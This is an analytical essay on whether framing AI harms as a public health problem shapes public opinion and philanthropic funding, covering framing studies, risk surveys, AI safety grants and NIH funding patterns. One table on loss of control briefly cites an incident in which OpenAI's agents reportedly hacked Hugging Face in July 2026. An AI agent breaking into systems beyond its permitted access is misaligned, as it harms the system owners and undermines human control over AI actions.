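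There is far more research on climate change, which campaigners have described as a threat to nature, national security and health. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* describes an early experiment in which Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans one of three articles in December 2010. Each article was about 610 words long and used a different one of these frames. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

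The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, though the difference in hope was only marginally significant. The security article produced the most anger, especially among people who already doubted climate change, even though campaigners had expected talk of national security to win over conservatives. The sentence in the health article that gave hope to the most readers (57 per cent) was about redesigning towns for walking and cycling. Those readers may have been responding to an attractive remedy more than to the idea of climate change as a health problem.

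Later studies give the health frame mixed support. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies with 183,486 participants. It counts the 2010 experiment as finding no difference in hope, and in another study high school agriculture students felt less hope with a health frame than with an environmental one. The results for policy support are more favorable to the health frame.

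| Outcome | Health frame compared with an environmental frame |
|---|---|
| Seeing the problem as a threat | Higher in 2 studies |
| Support for environmental policies | Higher in 6 studies, no different in 4 |
| Intention to campaign | No different in 4 studies |
| Actual campaigning, such as signing a petition | No different in 4 studies, lower in 2 |

People who read about health were often more willing to support a policy but no more willing to do anything about the problem, except that they took more care of themselves, for instance by checking air quality. Chan and colleagues suggest that health messages work best for actions with a quick personal benefit. If that is also true of AI, a health campaign might persuade parents to supervise their children's chatbot use but not to write to a legislator.

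Few of the studies compared health with security, the contrast most relevant to AI. In those that did, the health frame did not produce more hope or a stronger intention to act than the security frame, though readers in one study spent longer on the health articles. In another experiment, which described species loss as a danger to health, readers of a more catastrophic version felt less threatened than readers of a milder version with the same facts. People who write about extinction from AI might want to know whether catastrophic descriptions of AI risk have the same effect.

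Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Only 8 of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of the reviewers' five quality criteria. The others often fell short because the researchers had not reported how they assigned participants.

A deeper problem with applying these results to AI is that changing the frame also changes the harm and the remedy. Describing climate change as a health problem gives people another reason to cut emissions, which is already the goal under the environmental frame. But a reader moved by an article on AI and self-harm might support crisis protocols for chatbots and have no opinion on alignment research. A health frame could therefore raise support for AI regulation in general without raising support for every kind.

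### How people rank the risks

Rankings of AI risks vary partly because a risk can score high on likelihood but low on impact, or the reverse, as existential risks did in a survey of experts and voters by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The voters, surveyed in October 2023, rated AI risks in general as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. The experts were mostly young men who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and only 120 of the 8,000 the researchers emailed agreed to take part.

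Other polls asked different questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites one that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, and Trippenbach and colleagues report a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025.

| What people had to do | Result for extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|
| Say whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (1,001 US voters, July 2023) | 70 per cent agreed |
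| Say whether loss of control concerned them (several polls, including the one in five countries) | About 60 per cent were concerned, close to the figures for relationships (60 per cent) and jobs (57 per cent) |
| Rate likelihood and impact separately (400 US voters, October 2023) | Less likely than other risks, but more damaging |
| Choose the message most likely to make them act (1,063 Americans, October 2025) | Last of six themes |

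The answers are compatible, even though a campaigner on either side could pick one row and claim the public's support. Someone can agree that extinction deserves attention, think it unlikely, and sign a petition about jobs.

Even separate ratings of likelihood and impact can't simply be multiplied to rank risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured impact on a slider from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Suppose a voter rated extinction 10 per cent likely with an impact of 95 out of 100, and a loss of privacy 70 per cent likely with an impact of 60. Multiplying would score the loss of privacy more than four times as high as extinction, because the slider stops at 100 and makes extinction less than twice as bad. An expected DALY calculation has no such ceiling, which is one reason it can produce the opposite order.

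The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues in late 2025 also used a scale with a ceiling. Its top level included both a million deaths and $100 billion in financial losses. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 lives, so two harms that differ a hundredfold could get the same score. The experts rated five risks most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. These scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close for their order to mean much.

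The order changed when the same experts were asked to name their three greatest concerns. The category closest to chatbot dependence, overreliance on AI and unsafe use, ranked eighth out of 24 as a concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that risks outside their own fields came to mind more easily.

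The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. With these precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent, the same as for environmental harm with precautions. These estimates give funders rare evidence of where experts expect effort to help. However, larger risks had more room to fall, and the experts may have had different precautions in mind.

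A newer survey made people choose between aims. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries, including Brazil, China and India, to compare hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The results show some public support for regulation, but not which of the five example risks a government should start with.

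### From attitudes to priorities

Public attitudes are better evidence of what voters would accept than of what governments will do first. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy depends mostly on elites and institutions when the public rarely thinks about a subject. AI was such a subject in June 2025, when people in the five countries they studied ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If that research is right, talk of extinction could have changed what legislators did without changing what the public worried about, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would not have detected the effect on legislators.

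Researchers can study officials directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. A field experiment would be even better. Chan and colleagues describe one involving 335 members of the Canadian Parliament, which found no evidence that a health frame did more than an environmental one to make them post in favour of climate action. A similar experiment on AI could send some legislators a briefing on extinction, others a briefing on self-harm and the rest nothing, then count their questions about each risk over the following year. If the extinction group asked fewer questions about self-harm than the group that received nothing, that would be evidence that the extinction briefing distracted legislators from self-harm.

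Attitudes could matter more if the public became more interested in AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and the pause letter, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide. Search data are a crude guide, but they fit the idea that people respond to a harm they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues hope such interest will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit it might produce only age limits on chatbots, which could satisfy many worried parents but would do nothing about loss of control.

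## Where does the money go, and has the public health frame moved it?

Budgets are better evidence of priorities than opinion polls, because a funder who pays for one kind of work has less left for another. Most of the money that large donors have set aside for AI risks goes to preventing catastrophes. Some donors also pay for work on the harms of current AI. Few of them describe those harms as a health problem, and there is no good evidence that the public health frame persuaded them to give.

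### Current funding

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, puts its AI safety giving at $409 million in 2025 and projects that it will allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion for 2026. For 2025, Manifund added up the public grants of two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient counted its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

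The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on what it calls AI resilience. Its head, Zaremba, lists four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: preventing engineered pandemics, defending critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and addressing AI's impact on young people. Few other funders put teenagers' safety in the same programme as pandemics and loss of control. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. By November it had not published a list of the grants, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to work on young people.

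Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The announcement by the MacArthur Foundation, a member, lists five areas, and health is not one of them: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security area covers topics from driverless cars to automated lending decisions, so a grant on dangerous chatbots might fit there. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the coalition's first pooled grants, which went to groups working on civil liberties, journalism, workers' rights and education. DAIR, which published the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the 2023 pause letter, received $500,000. None of the grants' stated purposes mentions health.

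The OpenAI Foundation also supports community groups. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it gave $40.5 million to 208 of them in December 2025, completed the $50 million fund with a further $9.5 million, and promised another $50 million for 2026.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409 million | AI safety | Manifund |
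| Coefficient Giving | 2026, planned | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks | Manifund |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, to September | Over $150 million | Biosecurity | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | 2026, being finalised in June | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Zaremba |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | 2025 and 2026 | $50 million, then another $50 million | Community groups | OpenAI Foundation |
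| Humanity AI | Five years from autumn 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | MacArthur Foundation |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $60 million | AI safety | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026, main round | $63 million | Humanity's long-term survival, mostly AI risk | Manifund |

### Problems with adding it up

Manifund lists 13 AI safety funders, whose figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for more than half in both years. These totals are rough because money that one funder gives to another may be counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and now makes grants itself. Manifund thinks this double counting doesn't change the overall picture much.

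Humanity AI's $500 million total could lead to a similar error. Its members make many of their grants through their own programmes, so someone who added Mellon's AI grants to the total might count them twice. The $500 million also covers five years, which averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient plans for 2026.

People can also easily mistake approved grants for money already paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out only about $200 million.

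Only some of the money for near-term harms is public health money. A grant to protect artists from having their work copied, or to help a library hold meetings about AI, addresses the effects of current systems but may never affect anyone's health. A health grant from an AI funder doesn't necessarily count either. The OpenAI Foundation's first $100 million for life sciences pays for using AI against diseases such as Alzheimer's, which would not help determine whether chatbots make teenagers depressed.

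The table's largest gap is in public and medical research funding. Manifund covers AI safety funders, so its list would probably leave out a grant to study chatbots and depression if the money came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the British health charity Wellcome, a UK research council or a technology company. Their absence from the table doesn't show that they spend nothing on AI's health harms. The public programmes that Manifund does mention support technical work. They include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million partly funded by AI companies, and an American programme offering universities about $1.5 million each for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

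NIH spending on AI risks would be hard to find even in the agency's own accounts, because it sorts grants by disease and research area. A project on chatbots and suicide could be listed under self-harm, depression or both, and neither category has AI in its name.

### Does burden decide health budgets?

Even if donors accepted that AI was a public health problem, they might not fund work on its harms in proportion to the burden. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared disease burden, measured in DALYs, with spending by the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research.

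*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum et al., 2011) compared what the NIH spent on 29 conditions in 2006 with the burden each had caused in 2004. DALYs predicted spending better than deaths or the number of people who were ill, but they explained only 33 per cent of the variation between conditions. A condition with twice the DALYs of another received about 37 per cent more money on average. An earlier study had found that DALYs explained 39 per cent of the variation in 1996. Between 1996 and 2006, the Institute of Medicine reviewed how the NIH set priorities, at Congress's request, and recommended more attention to burden.

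| Condition | DALYs, 2004 | NIH spending, 2006 | Spending per DALY | Compared with what burden predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583,000 | $2,902 million | $5,000 | $2,474 million more |
| Diabetes | 1,473,000 | $1,038 million | $700 | $390 million more |
| Injuries | 4,484,000 | $355 million | $79 | $691 million less |
| Depression | 4,564,000 | $335 million | $73 | $719 million less |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 1,647,000 | $67 million | $41 | $613 million less |

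Gillum and colleagues also tested whether public interest, measured by charity fundraising, was linked to NIH funding. Diseases whose charities raised more money received more from the NIH, even after allowing for disease burden, and including fundraising raised the share of variation explained to 41 per cent. Rich charities may lobby well, but well-funded fields may also produce the discoveries and patient groups that attract donations.

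Past funding predicted National Institutes of Health spending on a disease far better than the disease's burden did. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019*, found that burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in 2019 spending across 46 diseases, while 2008 spending explained 88 per cent. After they accounted for 2008 spending, burden added nothing statistically significant. Diseases whose burden had grown did not reliably gain money, as the correlation between change in burden and change in funding was only 0.08. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, which covers 38 disease categories, similarly reports that burden explained 31 per cent of the variation in spending in 2017.

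NIH funding for self-harm did rise, from $50 million to $117 million adjusted for inflation, although self-harm's share of the American disease burden fell slightly. Self-harm still received only 0.3 per cent of the NIH budget while causing 1.7 per cent of all DALYs. That is about $61 per DALY, compared with $7,300 for HIV/AIDS.

The most recent of these studies, *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024), found an even weaker link. It excluded HIV/AIDS because it distorted the results, and found that DALYs explained between 5 and 23 per cent of the variation in funding in the years examined. This differs from the other studies partly because Gillum and Ballreich used logarithms, which limit the influence of a few very large budgets, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. They attribute the recent decline in the correlation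 to Alzheimer's disease. Congress greatly increased funding for Alzheimer's research from 2016, although the disease's share of the burden had barely changed.

Funding that doesn't match disease burden may still be justified, since a disease with a small burden may be close to a cure. Research on one disease can also help treat another, as when HIV research helped produce treatments for hepatitis C. But Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific opportunity explains the pattern, since the same diseases are unlikely to have offered the best chances of a breakthrough for more than a decade. They think it more likely that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease defend its budget.

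This suggests that a DALY total for AI may not attract money by itself. AI's health harms are new, so they have no established budget. The increase in Alzheimer's funding shows that legislators can create one quickly if they want to, whether or not the burden rises.

### Why some causes win priority

Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives*, offer a broader explanation of which health causes leaders support. They group 11 factors into four categories:

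- Actors: whether the people working on the problem agree, have respected leaders and strong institutions, and have grassroots groups behind them.
- Ideas: whether those people share a description of the problem, and whether their public description persuades the politicians who control money.
- Political context: whether an event such as a disaster or a major conference creates an opening, and whether international institutions can organise a response.
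- The issue itself: whether it is easy to measure, severe, and solvable by cheap and proven means.

Severity is only one of the 11 factors. Shiffman and Smith's main case was the campaign to make childbirth safer, which UN agencies and the World Bank launched in Nairobi in 1987. Roughly half a million women a year were dying in pregnancy or childbirth, and the campaign aimed to halve that number by 2000. Twenty years after the launch, nearly everyone they interviewed thought it had failed to win enough political support. Its experts had spent much of that time divided between those who wanted emergency care for women with complications and those who put more weight on prevention and work in villages.

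Public health researchers who study AI could have the same trouble. They already disagree about whether to begin with long-term studies, crisis protocols or a moratorium. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's shared agenda may help with mental health, but it doesn't cover triage or air pollution.

Applied to two of the AI risks, the framework gives a mixed forecast.

| Category | Self-harm linked to chatbots | Loss of control |
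|---|---|---|
| Actors | Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and a new research coalition | Well-funded organisations and prominent scientists, with less popular support |
| Ideas | A danger to children, which is easy to picture | A threat comparable to nuclear war, which many people find hard to picture |
| Political context | Deaths and lawsuits have created an opening | So have incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
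| The issue itself | No reliable count of deaths, but some cheap remedies | No past cases to count and no proven remedy |

Loss of control does poorly on the last row, yet it attracts far more philanthropic money. Shiffman and Smith wrote about political leaders, who usually need a coalition behind them before they act. When a foundation has only one or two donors, advocates need to convince only those donors, so a persuasive argument can be enough without a mass movement. The framework may therefore be a better guide to what governments will do about AI than to what philanthropists will fund.

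Shiffman and Smith's framework is also hard to prove wrong, because they accept that no factor is necessary or sufficient. HIV/AIDS won support although its experts quarrelled, and polio eradication kept its funding although few people still caught the disease. Their 23 interviews about one campaign were not enough to work out how much each factor mattered. They show that a frame needs to suit its audience. Advocates described HIV/AIDS at different times as a health problem, a development issue, a humanitarian crisis and a security threat, and a finance minister may care more about the economic cost of a disease than a health minister does. The public health frame for AI might persuade health agencies but not a donor in San Francisco.

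### How a funder can hold several views

A funder who finds both framings plausible can support both. Coefficient Giving divides its money between "worldviews", its term for sets of assumptions about whose welfare counts, what evidence to trust and how change happens. Its *Worldview Diversification* names four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. Each worldview has its own standards, so Coefficient Giving doesn't have to compare a grant to prevent a pandemic with a grant for vaccines on a common scale.

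Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, set out the original case for this. An obvious objection is that a charity, unlike an investor, can't go bankrupt by doing no good, so it should back its best guess with everything it has. In reply, Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, points to diminishing returns. He guesses that in a small field, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of which does five times as much good as each of the others:

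- All ten units on the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units of good.
- One unit on each: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 units of good.

Splitting the money does more good even though the funder knows which worldview is best. If the best one did 50 times as much good as the others, concentrating the money would do more good, by 100 to 59. Karnofsky acknowledges that the argument therefore works only when the worldviews are fairly close in value, and people who put extinction first often think they are far apart.

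In his second argument, he imagines people with different values who must agree on a rule before they know which of them will be rich. They would probably agree that whoever becomes rich should spend some of the money on what the others care about, because the others would gain a great deal at little loss to the rich person.

Coefficient's main argument today is that some values have no common unit. An earlier Open Philanthropy update illustrates this with chickens. If a funder measures everything in human lives, even a modest chance that chickens matter makes helping billions of them look like the best use of money. But if the funder measures everything in chicken lives, a modest chance that humans matter vastly more makes helping humans look best, and arithmetic alone can't determine which unit to start with.

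The argument from incommensurable values is weaker for AI risks than for chicken welfare, because expected DALYs already measure self-harm and extinction on one scale, at least for people alive now. A funder could still split its budget because it distrusts estimates of the probability of extinction or expects diminishing returns, but it would be harder to argue that the two harms can't be compared at all.

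In an update, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its money for work on the long-term future and about a tenth for straightforward charity. The amounts for 2026 look more even. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces an increase from $175 million to $1 billion for the health charities that GiveWell recommends. That is about as much as Coefficient plans to spend on catastrophic risks. Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off.

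The document also states that a health grant should save a year of healthy life for every $100, so $1 billion at that price would buy 10 million healthy years. To avert as many expected DALYs among people alive now, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 41,000. That is plausible if the risk over the next century is 1 per cent, because the work would need to remove only about a four-hundredth of it, but impossible if the risk is 1 in 100,000, because the whole risk is then smaller than the required reduction.

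AI's near-term harms may get little money from either budget. They are too small for a fund that aims to prevent catastrophes, and a global health fund would compare work on them with vaccinating children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the earlier invented example, $10 million spent on crisis protocols and triage audits averted 5,000 DALYs at $2,000 each, which is 20 times Coefficient's limit. To meet the limit, the same money would have to avert 100,000 DALYs, the whole assumed burden of AI's near-term harms for a year, or the projects would have to keep working for about 20 years. A campaign that won a lasting national rule for chatbots might meet the limit, but most audits of a single hospital would not. So a funder can take both public health and extinction risk seriously and still have good reason, by its own standards, to spend almost nothing on the health harms of current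 AI.

### Separate tracks for freedom and fairness

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose main concern is extinction from AI. Since 2024 it has run two special tracks beside its Main Track, one for freedom and one for fairness, each with evaluators chosen for their commitment to that value. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful, and a fair one as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life. The organisers feared that evaluators who had to reach a consensus would neglect values that only the political left or right tends to champion.

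The Fairness track is close to what public health researchers mean by equity. It covers how AI could "empower the disempowered", and its organisers worry that advantaged people will shift the harms of AI onto those already worse off. The planned budgets come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications, and Manifund reports the results as of mid-October.

| Track | Planned for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
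|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender", counted separately | No separate budget | $10.40 million |
| Total | $14–28 million | $63.13 million |

The Freedom Track received nearly eight times its planned maximum and became the largest of the three, while the Fairness Track received twice its maximum. Much of the extra money came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and provided $29.03 million, but that doesn't explain why so much went to the Freedom Track. A planned split between values is evidently a weak commitment when funders can change the amounts later. The figures may change again, since SFF has already revised them down and withdrawn one recommendation.

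SFF gives little encouragement to applicants seeking money for work on data-centre pollution. It ran a separate climate round in 2026 with $2–4 million, but its call for applications described AI's present effect on the environment as "tiny on a global scale". That fits the estimate that data centres cause less than 1 per cent of American deaths from outdoor particles, though a national estimate doesn't show the effect on people living beside the Southaven turbines.

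### Did the frame attract the money?

Four explanations could account for the growth in AI funding, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should come first | What should gain |
|---|---|---|
| The public health frame attracts money | Health language becomes common, then grants rise | Work on chatbots, triage and air pollution alike |
| Money spreads the frame | Grants rise, then applicants adopt health language | Existing projects under new titles |
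| Deaths and lawsuits drive both | A well-publicised case, then more grants and more health language | Work on chatbots and young people |
| Donors have more money and expect powerful AI sooner | Fortunes grow and AI improves | Many causes at once, including some unrelated to AI |

Coefficient's growth fits the last row best. It says it is spending more on AI because powerful systems may arrive within a few years and new donors may soon enter the field. In 2026 it has also expanded its work on biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, which the framing of AI's harms can't explain. Coefficient is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and its leader has a background in public health. The journalist Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, originally joined to research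 global public health and was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI.

If the public health frame has influenced any funding, the best candidate is the OpenAI Foundation's interest in young people. Zaremba wants independent research on how AI affects children's development and relationships, followed by safety standards for every AI product. Parikh and colleagues and the WHO workshop asked for much the same, but Zaremba mentions neither, and he compares AI to fire and electricity instead of tobacco or pollution. The programme also leaves out triage and air pollution, as we would expect if it were a response to deaths and lawsuits. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and the foundation owns part of the company, so it has reasons to care about this harm however epidemiologists describe it.

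Humanity AI is harder to explain in any of these ways. It announced its plans in October 2025, two months after news of a teenager's suicide had pushed up searches for AI regulation, but ten foundations probably need more than two months to agree on $500 million. Its members mostly chose areas they already worked in, such as the arts, education and labour. Ballreich and colleagues found a similar pattern at the NIH, where old priorities predicted new spending.

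Money can spread a frame. Carter and Gevorkian note that after Congress increased funding for Alzheimer's, some researchers added the disease to grant applications that had little to do with it. A large call for research on AI and mental health would probably have a similar effect on psychologists who now study social media. Funders also pay for persuasion directly. Humanity AI supports training for journalists who report on AI, and the Future of Life Institute pays people who make online content about AI's dangers.

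One of that institute's staff told the Chapel Hill conference that AI had created a public health emergency, so its grants are a useful test of whether the framing affects funding. Manifund reports that the institute made eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million. The two largest went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI. In September 2026, the institute's programme for content creators prioritised the race to replace people, escalating harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. There is little sign yet that health language has changed what the institute funds, although the list for 2026 has not appeared, and the grants don't include its spending on its own campaigns.

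Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would need the dates, amounts and application texts for individual grants from health agencies, charities and companies, along with the rejected applications. They could then check whether health language appeared before or after the funding, and whether projects changed in substance or only in title. It would also help to compare funding for work on chatbots and on triage, because triage has strong evidence of bias but no equally well-known death. If funding for both rose after health agencies began to describe AI as a hazard, the frame would be a more likely cause than the lawsuits.

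An experiment would be even more convincing. SFF already asks about a dozen evaluators to consider the same applications. It could show half of them a summary that describes a project as protecting public health and the other half one that describes it as reducing catastrophic risk, then compare how much funding each group recommends. With more than a hundred projects in a round, even a moderate effect might be visible. But the evaluators all work for donors who already care about AI safety, so health agencies would need to run their own version.
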